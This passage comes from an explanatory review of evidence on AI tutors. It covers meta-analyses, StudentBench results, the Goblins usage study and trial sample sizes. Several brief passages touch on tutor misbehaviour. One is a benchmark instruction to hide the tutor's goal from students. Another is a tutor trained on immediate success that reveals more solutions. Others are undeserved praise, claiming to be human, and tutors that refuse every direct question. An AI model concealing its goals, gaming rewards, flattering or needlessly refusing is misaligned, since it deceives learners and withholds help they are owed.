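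The adjusted average of 0.20 SD is close to Contractor and Reyes's 0.19 SD, but the agreement is weak confirmation. Adjusting for missing studies doesn't correct flaws in the published ones, so the adjusted average still reflects any unfair comparisons and tests taken with AI.

Publication bias may also be less severe in some subjects. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of generative AI in math, found weak evidence against such bias. Its average effect after adjustment is 0.50 SD, with a range from zero to 0.72. A substantial benefit is therefore possible, though better-controlled math trials, such as those in Turkey and Tennessee, have found much smaller benefits.

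Beth Tipton, a meta-analysis expert at Northwestern University, told Barshay that it is "crazy" to pool every use of AI in education. Asking whether AI works is like asking whether math education works, since the answer depends on how people teach it. An average would be more useful for a narrower question, such as whether chatbot hints help more than worked solutions, but few experiments have tested this.

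### How few studies can show cause and effect

In their first 2026 review, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford identified 20 strong papers among more than 800. Much of the research involved adults or short experiments, such as a single 20-minute session. None of the strong papers measured effects on students in US schools.

By the November update, the number had grown to 52. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the total as 1,686 papers, so the share was still only about 3 percent. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Five of the new studies were about students in US schools, and Walker, Fesler and colleagues warn in the update against applying the findings broadly to schools there.

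Random assignment alone doesn't make a study useful for choosing a tutor. The AI Hub for Education, the Stanford project behind the reviews, lists 166 papers as randomized trials in its online repository, including one on whether flattering chatbots make people less satisfied with human company.

In Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Ben Williamson warns that weak academic work could leave big technology firms as the main source of trusted evidence. Google's trial in Sierra Leone is an early example of a company doing its own research. Independent tests and public data are more important when a company is involved, though its involvement doesn't make a result wrong.

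## How to test whether an AI tutor serves the learner

A learner has several interests in a tutor:

- being able to do the work alone later, in an exam, the next course or a job
- judging correctly what they know, so that they study the right things
- still wanting to go on with the subject
- saving time
- honest treatment, which includes hearing when an answer is wrong.

What a learner asks for can conflict with what helps them learn. A student with twelve equations due in the morning may want a chatbot to supply the answers. That saves an hour, and the student will probably call the chatbot helpful. The harm shows up in the exam score, and even then the student may not connect it to the chatbot, as the Turkish trial found.

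Asking for an answer is sometimes reasonable. A student who can already solve a type of equation loses little by skipping another one, and a tutor that refuses every direct question wastes time and may drive students to ordinary ChatGPT. A good test therefore has to measure what students can do after tutoring, not just how often the tutor withholds answers.

Companies that sell AI tutors have reasons to judge them by measures other than learning. They see minutes of use, ratings and contract renewals every day, but they find out what students can do without the tutor only if somebody pays for a test.

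A tutor's instructions can also lead it to be dishonest with the student. StudentBench told its AI tutors that their ultimate goal was to maximize the student's score on the second test, but instructed them to "Never tell the student the goal is to maximize their post-test number". This probably did little harm, because the tutors couldn't see the second test and could raise the score only by teaching. But a company could use a similar instruction to hide a goal such as longer sessions.

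### Use, satisfaction and scores with AI

Students have to use a tutor to benefit from it, but using it more doesn't guarantee that they'll learn more. In the trial by Robinson and colleagues, children with helpers read more stories, but their reading scores didn't improve.

StudentBench allows a closer look because every session lasted an hour. Across 12 AI models, the number of messages students sent had little relation to how much they learned (rank correlation 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order on both measures). Among individual students in the quantitative section, every ten additional practice problems solved correctly were associated with a 5.6-point larger gain, after Northcutt and colleagues adjusted for starting scores. But students who learn quickly also solve more problems, so this doesn't show that the extra practice caused the larger gain. The count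 of correct answers also relied on the AI's own answer key.

Satisfaction helps show whether students want to continue, but it is weak evidence of what they have learned. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) quotes enthusiastic teachers and administrators from schools in its studies, then warns that a popular tool doesn't necessarily improve learning. For example, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ruffle&Riley, a system in which two chatbots teach from a script, engaged students more than reading did but had no significant short-term advantage in learning.

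Scores that students earn while using AI are the most misleading substitute for a measure of learning, because they look like test results. In the trial in Turkey, the chatbot with guardrails more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores unchanged.

### Whether expert ratings predict learning

Experts can judge a tutor within days by reading its lesson plans and conversations, without waiting for an exam. Their judgment is useful for choosing a tutor only if students learn more from the tutors that experts prefer.

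StudentBench is unusual because it has both ratings and learning gains for a dozen AI models. In its second study, 51 experienced GRE tutors compared pairs of lesson plans written for the same student, without knowing which model wrote each plan. Their 2,028 comparisons clearly separated most of the models, and Anthropic's Opus models did especially well.

Northcutt and colleagues also searched the conversations for six signs of good teaching. Examples are asking the student to explain something, and inviting an attempt at a problem within the tutor's first five messages. The table gives the average share of sessions with each sign for some of the tutors:

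| Tutor | Signs of good teaching | Learning gain in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 (9.8 to 15.4) |
| Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 87% | 16.0 (13.7 to 18.4) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71% | 15.7 (13.4 to 17.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 15.4 (13.1 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66% | 12.1 (9.7 to 14.5) |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 (12.4 to 17.3) |

Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two measures is about zero. The human tutors showed the fewest signs of good teaching, yet their students gained more than those of nine of the 12 models. This may be partly because the human tutors spoke while the AI tutors typed, and a rule about the first five messages works differently when turns are short and spoken.

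Teaching quality may still matter despite these results. The models' gains were so similar that chance could explain all the differences (p = 0.755), so there was little variation for the ratings to predict. But the margins of error are wide enough that two models could still differ by about 3 points, roughly half the AI tutors' advantage over unrelated videos. Good questioning may also matter more for a discouraged twelve-year-old than for a paid adult preparing for an exam.

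Fewer students disputed the marked answers when they used models whose practice problems the experts preferred. Students using GPT-5.4 mini disputed 11 percent of the quantitative problems they answered, but still gained 13 points on average. A school has good reason to avoid a tutor that marks correct answers wrong, even if test scores don't suffer.

Adding more teaching advice to a model's instructions had no clear effect on students' gains. In a pilot study, students gained 14.3 points when the tutor had brief instructions and 8.9 when it had detailed ones. The detailed instructions told the tutor to ask students for an attempt before giving hints and to ask them for explanations. With two newer models, students gained more when the tutor had the detailed instructions. Chance could explain both results, and the second comparison was between students from different periods.

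### What other tutoring benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Most tutoring benchmarks score a model's replies, so they can't measure whether students learn from those replies. In TutorBench, for example, one language model grades other models' replies in conversations that experts wrote for imaginary students.

Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of tutors built on language models and recorded the strongest evidence in each:

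| Evidence at least this strong | Studies |
|---|---|
| Ratings of teaching quality | 76 |
| Effects on the task or the student's behavior | 27 |
| Learning by real students | 10 |
| Learning that lasted or carried over to new material | 1 |

Many of the papers set out only to build a component or a rating method, so the low numbers at the bottom aren't all failures. But they leave few chances to check a rating against learning.

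Ratings do pass one basic check. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compares replies to the same student mistakes and reports higher ratings for expert human tutors than for novices, with the best models close to the experts.

Other results are harder to trust. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (2025), Conrad Borchers and Tianze Shou tested three models. The smallest, Llama3-8B, got the best ratings for teaching. Its replies to student errors passed 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the much stronger GPT-4o. Yet it produced the required three recommendations only 35 percent of the time, while GPT-4o almost always did. The small model may have taught better, or the rating may have rewarded something other than good teaching. The difference in ratings could also be due to chance, since the margins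 of error are 11 to 14 points.

Automatic grading adds another source of error. Adak and colleagues report that language models' ratings don't match human ratings on every aspect of teaching. A high benchmark score may therefore depend on a model's estimate of what a human expert would prefer, and the expert's preference may not predict learning.

Any of these measures becomes less reliable once developers train a tutor to score well on it. Adak and colleagues describe an experiment in which rewarding a tutor for students' immediate success made it reveal more solutions. A language model simulated the students in that experiment. Simulating students is cheap but risky, because teachers have found simulated students unrealistically attentive, and a tutor trained on them may work less well with real students.

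### Why the Goblins result is not an effect

Even a proper unassisted test can mislead if the study compares the wrong students. In 2025–26, about 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a math practice website with an AI tutor that can chat, talk and draw on a whiteboard. Jing Liu, who also led the Maryland trial, studied the results for Accelerate, a nonprofit research organization.

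Students who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end math test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay points out that this doesn't prove Goblins caused the difference, since the regular users may have been more motivated.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose Goblins teaches nothing. Half of the students are conscientious, and they finish the year 0.22 SD ahead of others with the same starting scores because they listen in class and do their homework. Three-quarters of the conscientious students use Goblins regularly, but only a quarter of the others do. Measured from the average of the less conscientious students:

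regular users: 0.75 × 0.22 = 0.165 SD

other students: 0.25 × 0.22 = 0.055 SD

difference: 0.165 − 0.055 = 0.11 SD

The useless program appears to have the same benefit as Goblins. Matching students on their starting scores doesn't remove this bias, because the two kinds of student started with the same scores. Bias could also make Goblins look less effective than it is, because teachers were encouraged to use it with struggling students, who, without it, might have improved less than their classmates.

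The small amount of practice is another reason for doubt. At the rate Eames and colleagues estimated for Khan Academy, a gain of 0.11 SD would take about 23 hours. Two Goblins problems take about five minutes, and only 6 percent of the students used the program for half an hour a week or more. Differences between the students are a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap, though Goblins could also be several times as effective per hour as older software.

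Goblins presents the result much more confidently. In *What Makes Goblins' Pedagogy So Effective?*, its chief executive, Sawyer Altman, writes that doing two problems a week makes as much difference as having the best teacher in the district instead of a mediocre one. He puts the effect at about 0.24 SD "of growth", more than twice the figure Barshay reports. The unit may explain the gap, since students' growth over a year usually varies less than their scores do.

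Altman adds that students who solved ten problems a week made almost two school years of progress in one. This doesn't strengthen the case, because the most conscientious students would probably be the heaviest users even if the program did nothing.

The study shows that many students used Goblins a little. Goblins says that 55 percent reached the level of use linked to higher scores, "about twelve times the reach" of Khan Academy in an earlier study. But the Khan Academy figure was for students who practiced 30 minutes a week, and a similarly small share of Goblins students practiced that much.

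Accelerate hopes to commission a randomized trial. Teachers could still choose the problems and students could still ignore them, as long as a lottery decided who had access.

### A trial with three groups

A trial of an AI tutor should have three groups with the same amount of class time. One uses the platform with AI, another uses the same platform with the AI turned off, and the third has ordinary teaching. This gives three comparisons:

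| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| With AI vs. without AI | What the AI adds |
| Without AI vs. ordinary teaching | What the practice software adds |
| With AI vs. ordinary teaching | What a school gets from the whole product |

The Khanmigo trial by Oreopoulos and Low had no group with the AI turned off, and the NUMI trial had no group with ordinary teaching.

Outsiders should write the tests and score them without knowing which group a student was in. Students should take one test right after the program and another several months later, both without AI. If the lessons covered equations such as 3x + 5 = 20, the tests could include:

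- another equation of the same kind
- a word problem about a taxi fare that leads to such an equation
- an inequality such as 3x + 5 > 20, which students learn to solve later.

A tutor that only teaches a routine might help with the first question but not the others.

The NUMI trial's comparison of practiced and unpracticed topics is also worth copying. *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), the team's analysis plan, makes it central. For students under the mastery rule, the results from the first exercise give:

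with AI: 40.2 − 34.1 = 6.1 points

without AI: 37.0 − 33.9 = 3.1 points

extra gain with AI: 6.1 − 3.1 = 3.0 points

The subtraction removes differences in general math ability between the groups. It would also remove any general improvement from the tutor, so researchers should also report the results for each topic separately. The plan is dated April 9, 2026, after the practice sessions. An earlier date would give outsiders more confidence that early results hadn't influenced the plan.

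Northcutt and colleagues argue that newer models may replace an AI tutor before the results of a long follow-up come out. This is a problem for choosing between models, but less so for finding out whether gains last. Their results for 12 very different models were similar, so a finding about one model may remain useful after its replacement. Researchers can also publish the results of the first test immediately and add those of the later test when they are ready.

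The later test needs a comparison group that still hasn't used the tutor, which the 19-university trial didn't have. Students may also use other chatbots at home, so researchers should ask all groups about this.

### Measuring the learner's other interests

Researchers can test how well students judge their own knowledge by asking them to predict their score before they see it. Suppose students with AI expect 15 correct answers out of 20 and get 12, while students without AI expect 12 and get 11. The AI raised scores by one question, but the students who used it overestimated their scores by three questions instead of one, so they may stop studying too early.

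Students' voluntary choices are a better measure of whether they want to keep learning than a satisfaction survey. Researchers could offer an optional set of problems without AI, or check who signs up for the next math course.

Study time should include homework as well as time in the program. A tutor that produces the same test score in 40 minutes instead of 60 has helped the student, even though the trial would show no effect on learning. If students finish sooner but score lower, they may have saved time by skipping the practice.

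Evaluators can read the conversation logs to check whether students used the tutor, copied answers or got wrong information, and whether the tutor gave undeserved praise or claimed to be human. The logs can't replace the test, and comparing heavy users with light users would repeat the problem with the Goblins study.

The average effect can hide harm to weaker students, who may copy more or struggle to read long replies. Researchers should plan to compare effects by starting score, include enough easy questions to measure weaker students' progress, and keep in the results students who stop using the tutor. The comparison needs a large trial, because detecting a difference in effect between the weaker and stronger halves takes about four times as many students as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

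### How many students a trial needs

The number of students depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a cheap program in ordinary schools, 0.10 SD is a reasonable choice. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning that if the true effect is 0.10 SD, the trial has an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant result. If a lottery assigns students individually:

students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² = 1,568

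The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power.

Assigning whole classes requires many more, because students in the same class tend to have similar scores. Researchers describe this similarity with the within-class correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With a correlation of 0.15 and 25 students in each class, the number grows by a factor of:

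1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

That makes about 7,200 students in each group. Starting scores bring the number down again, because researchers can subtract the differences that existed before the trial. If starting scores explain half of the variation, both within and between classes, the trial needs half as many students:

| Design | Students per group | Classes per group |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among students | 1,568 | – |
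| Lottery among classes | About 7,200 | 289 |
| Lottery among classes, with starting scores | About 3,600 | 145 |

Three groups would then need almost 11,000 students. A design that needs fewer students would randomly choose which classes get ordinary teaching, then randomly choose which students in the other classes get the AI. NUMI assigned students individually when they logged in. But students without the AI might look at a neighbor's screen, which would make the measured effect too small.

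Halving the effect quadruples the number of students needed to detect it. If a gain of 0.10 SD fades to 0.05 SD by the later test, the lottery among students would need 6,272 in each group. It would need just as many if only half of the students used the tutor, because that would also halve the average effect. Researchers should plan the sample size for the later test and add students to replace those who will have moved away.

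Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* describes a planned trial of at least 500 students. If 500 students were randomly assigned to two equal groups, the trial could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.25 SD, or 0.18 SD if starting scores explain half of the variation in final scores. If classes of 25 were randomly assigned instead, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about 0.38 SD, even after adjusting for starting scores in the same way. A trial of 500 students assigned by class could therefore miss an effect as large as that of a good human tutoring program.

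### Official standards and company research

The main official US standard of evidence covers education programs in general. It comes from a federal law, the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), which sorts evidence into tiers by study design. The top tier requires a randomized trial, while Tier 2 accepts a study that compares users with similar non-users. No tier requires a delayed test or a check on whether students rely on the AI.

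Accelerate's evaluations, including the Goblins study, were designed for ESSA Tier 2 and followed about 21,000 students in 14 states. The companies agreed to take part before they knew the results, and Accelerate promised to publish a summary of every study, whatever the result. This protects against the selective publication that has inflated many of the average effects reported for ChatGPT, but it doesn't solve the problem of motivated users, so "ESSA Tier 2" in an advertisement is not proof of an effect.

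Accelerate also cites a warning from EdReports, which reviews teaching materials, that evidence for an established product rarely applies to AI features added later. A company with a good trial of its practice software still needs to test its new chatbot.

The European Union's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it evaluates students' learning, including when the results steer what a student does next. Providers of such software must, among other things, manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight, but they don't have to show that students learn more.

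The quality of companies' own research varies widely, even within one company. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* presents the randomized trial in Sierra Leone alongside a study of 700 educators and 9,000 students in northern Italy. In Italy, teachers who used Gemini to prepare materials reported that 80 to 99 percent of students in each class had mastered the planned skills. These teachers were judging their own lessons. Google also gives no figure for similar classes without Gemini, so the result could be normal for these schools.

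Google's announcement mentions no delayed test in either country. Adding one in Sierra Leone a year later would have been cheap, as long as the comparison classes hadn't started using Gemini.
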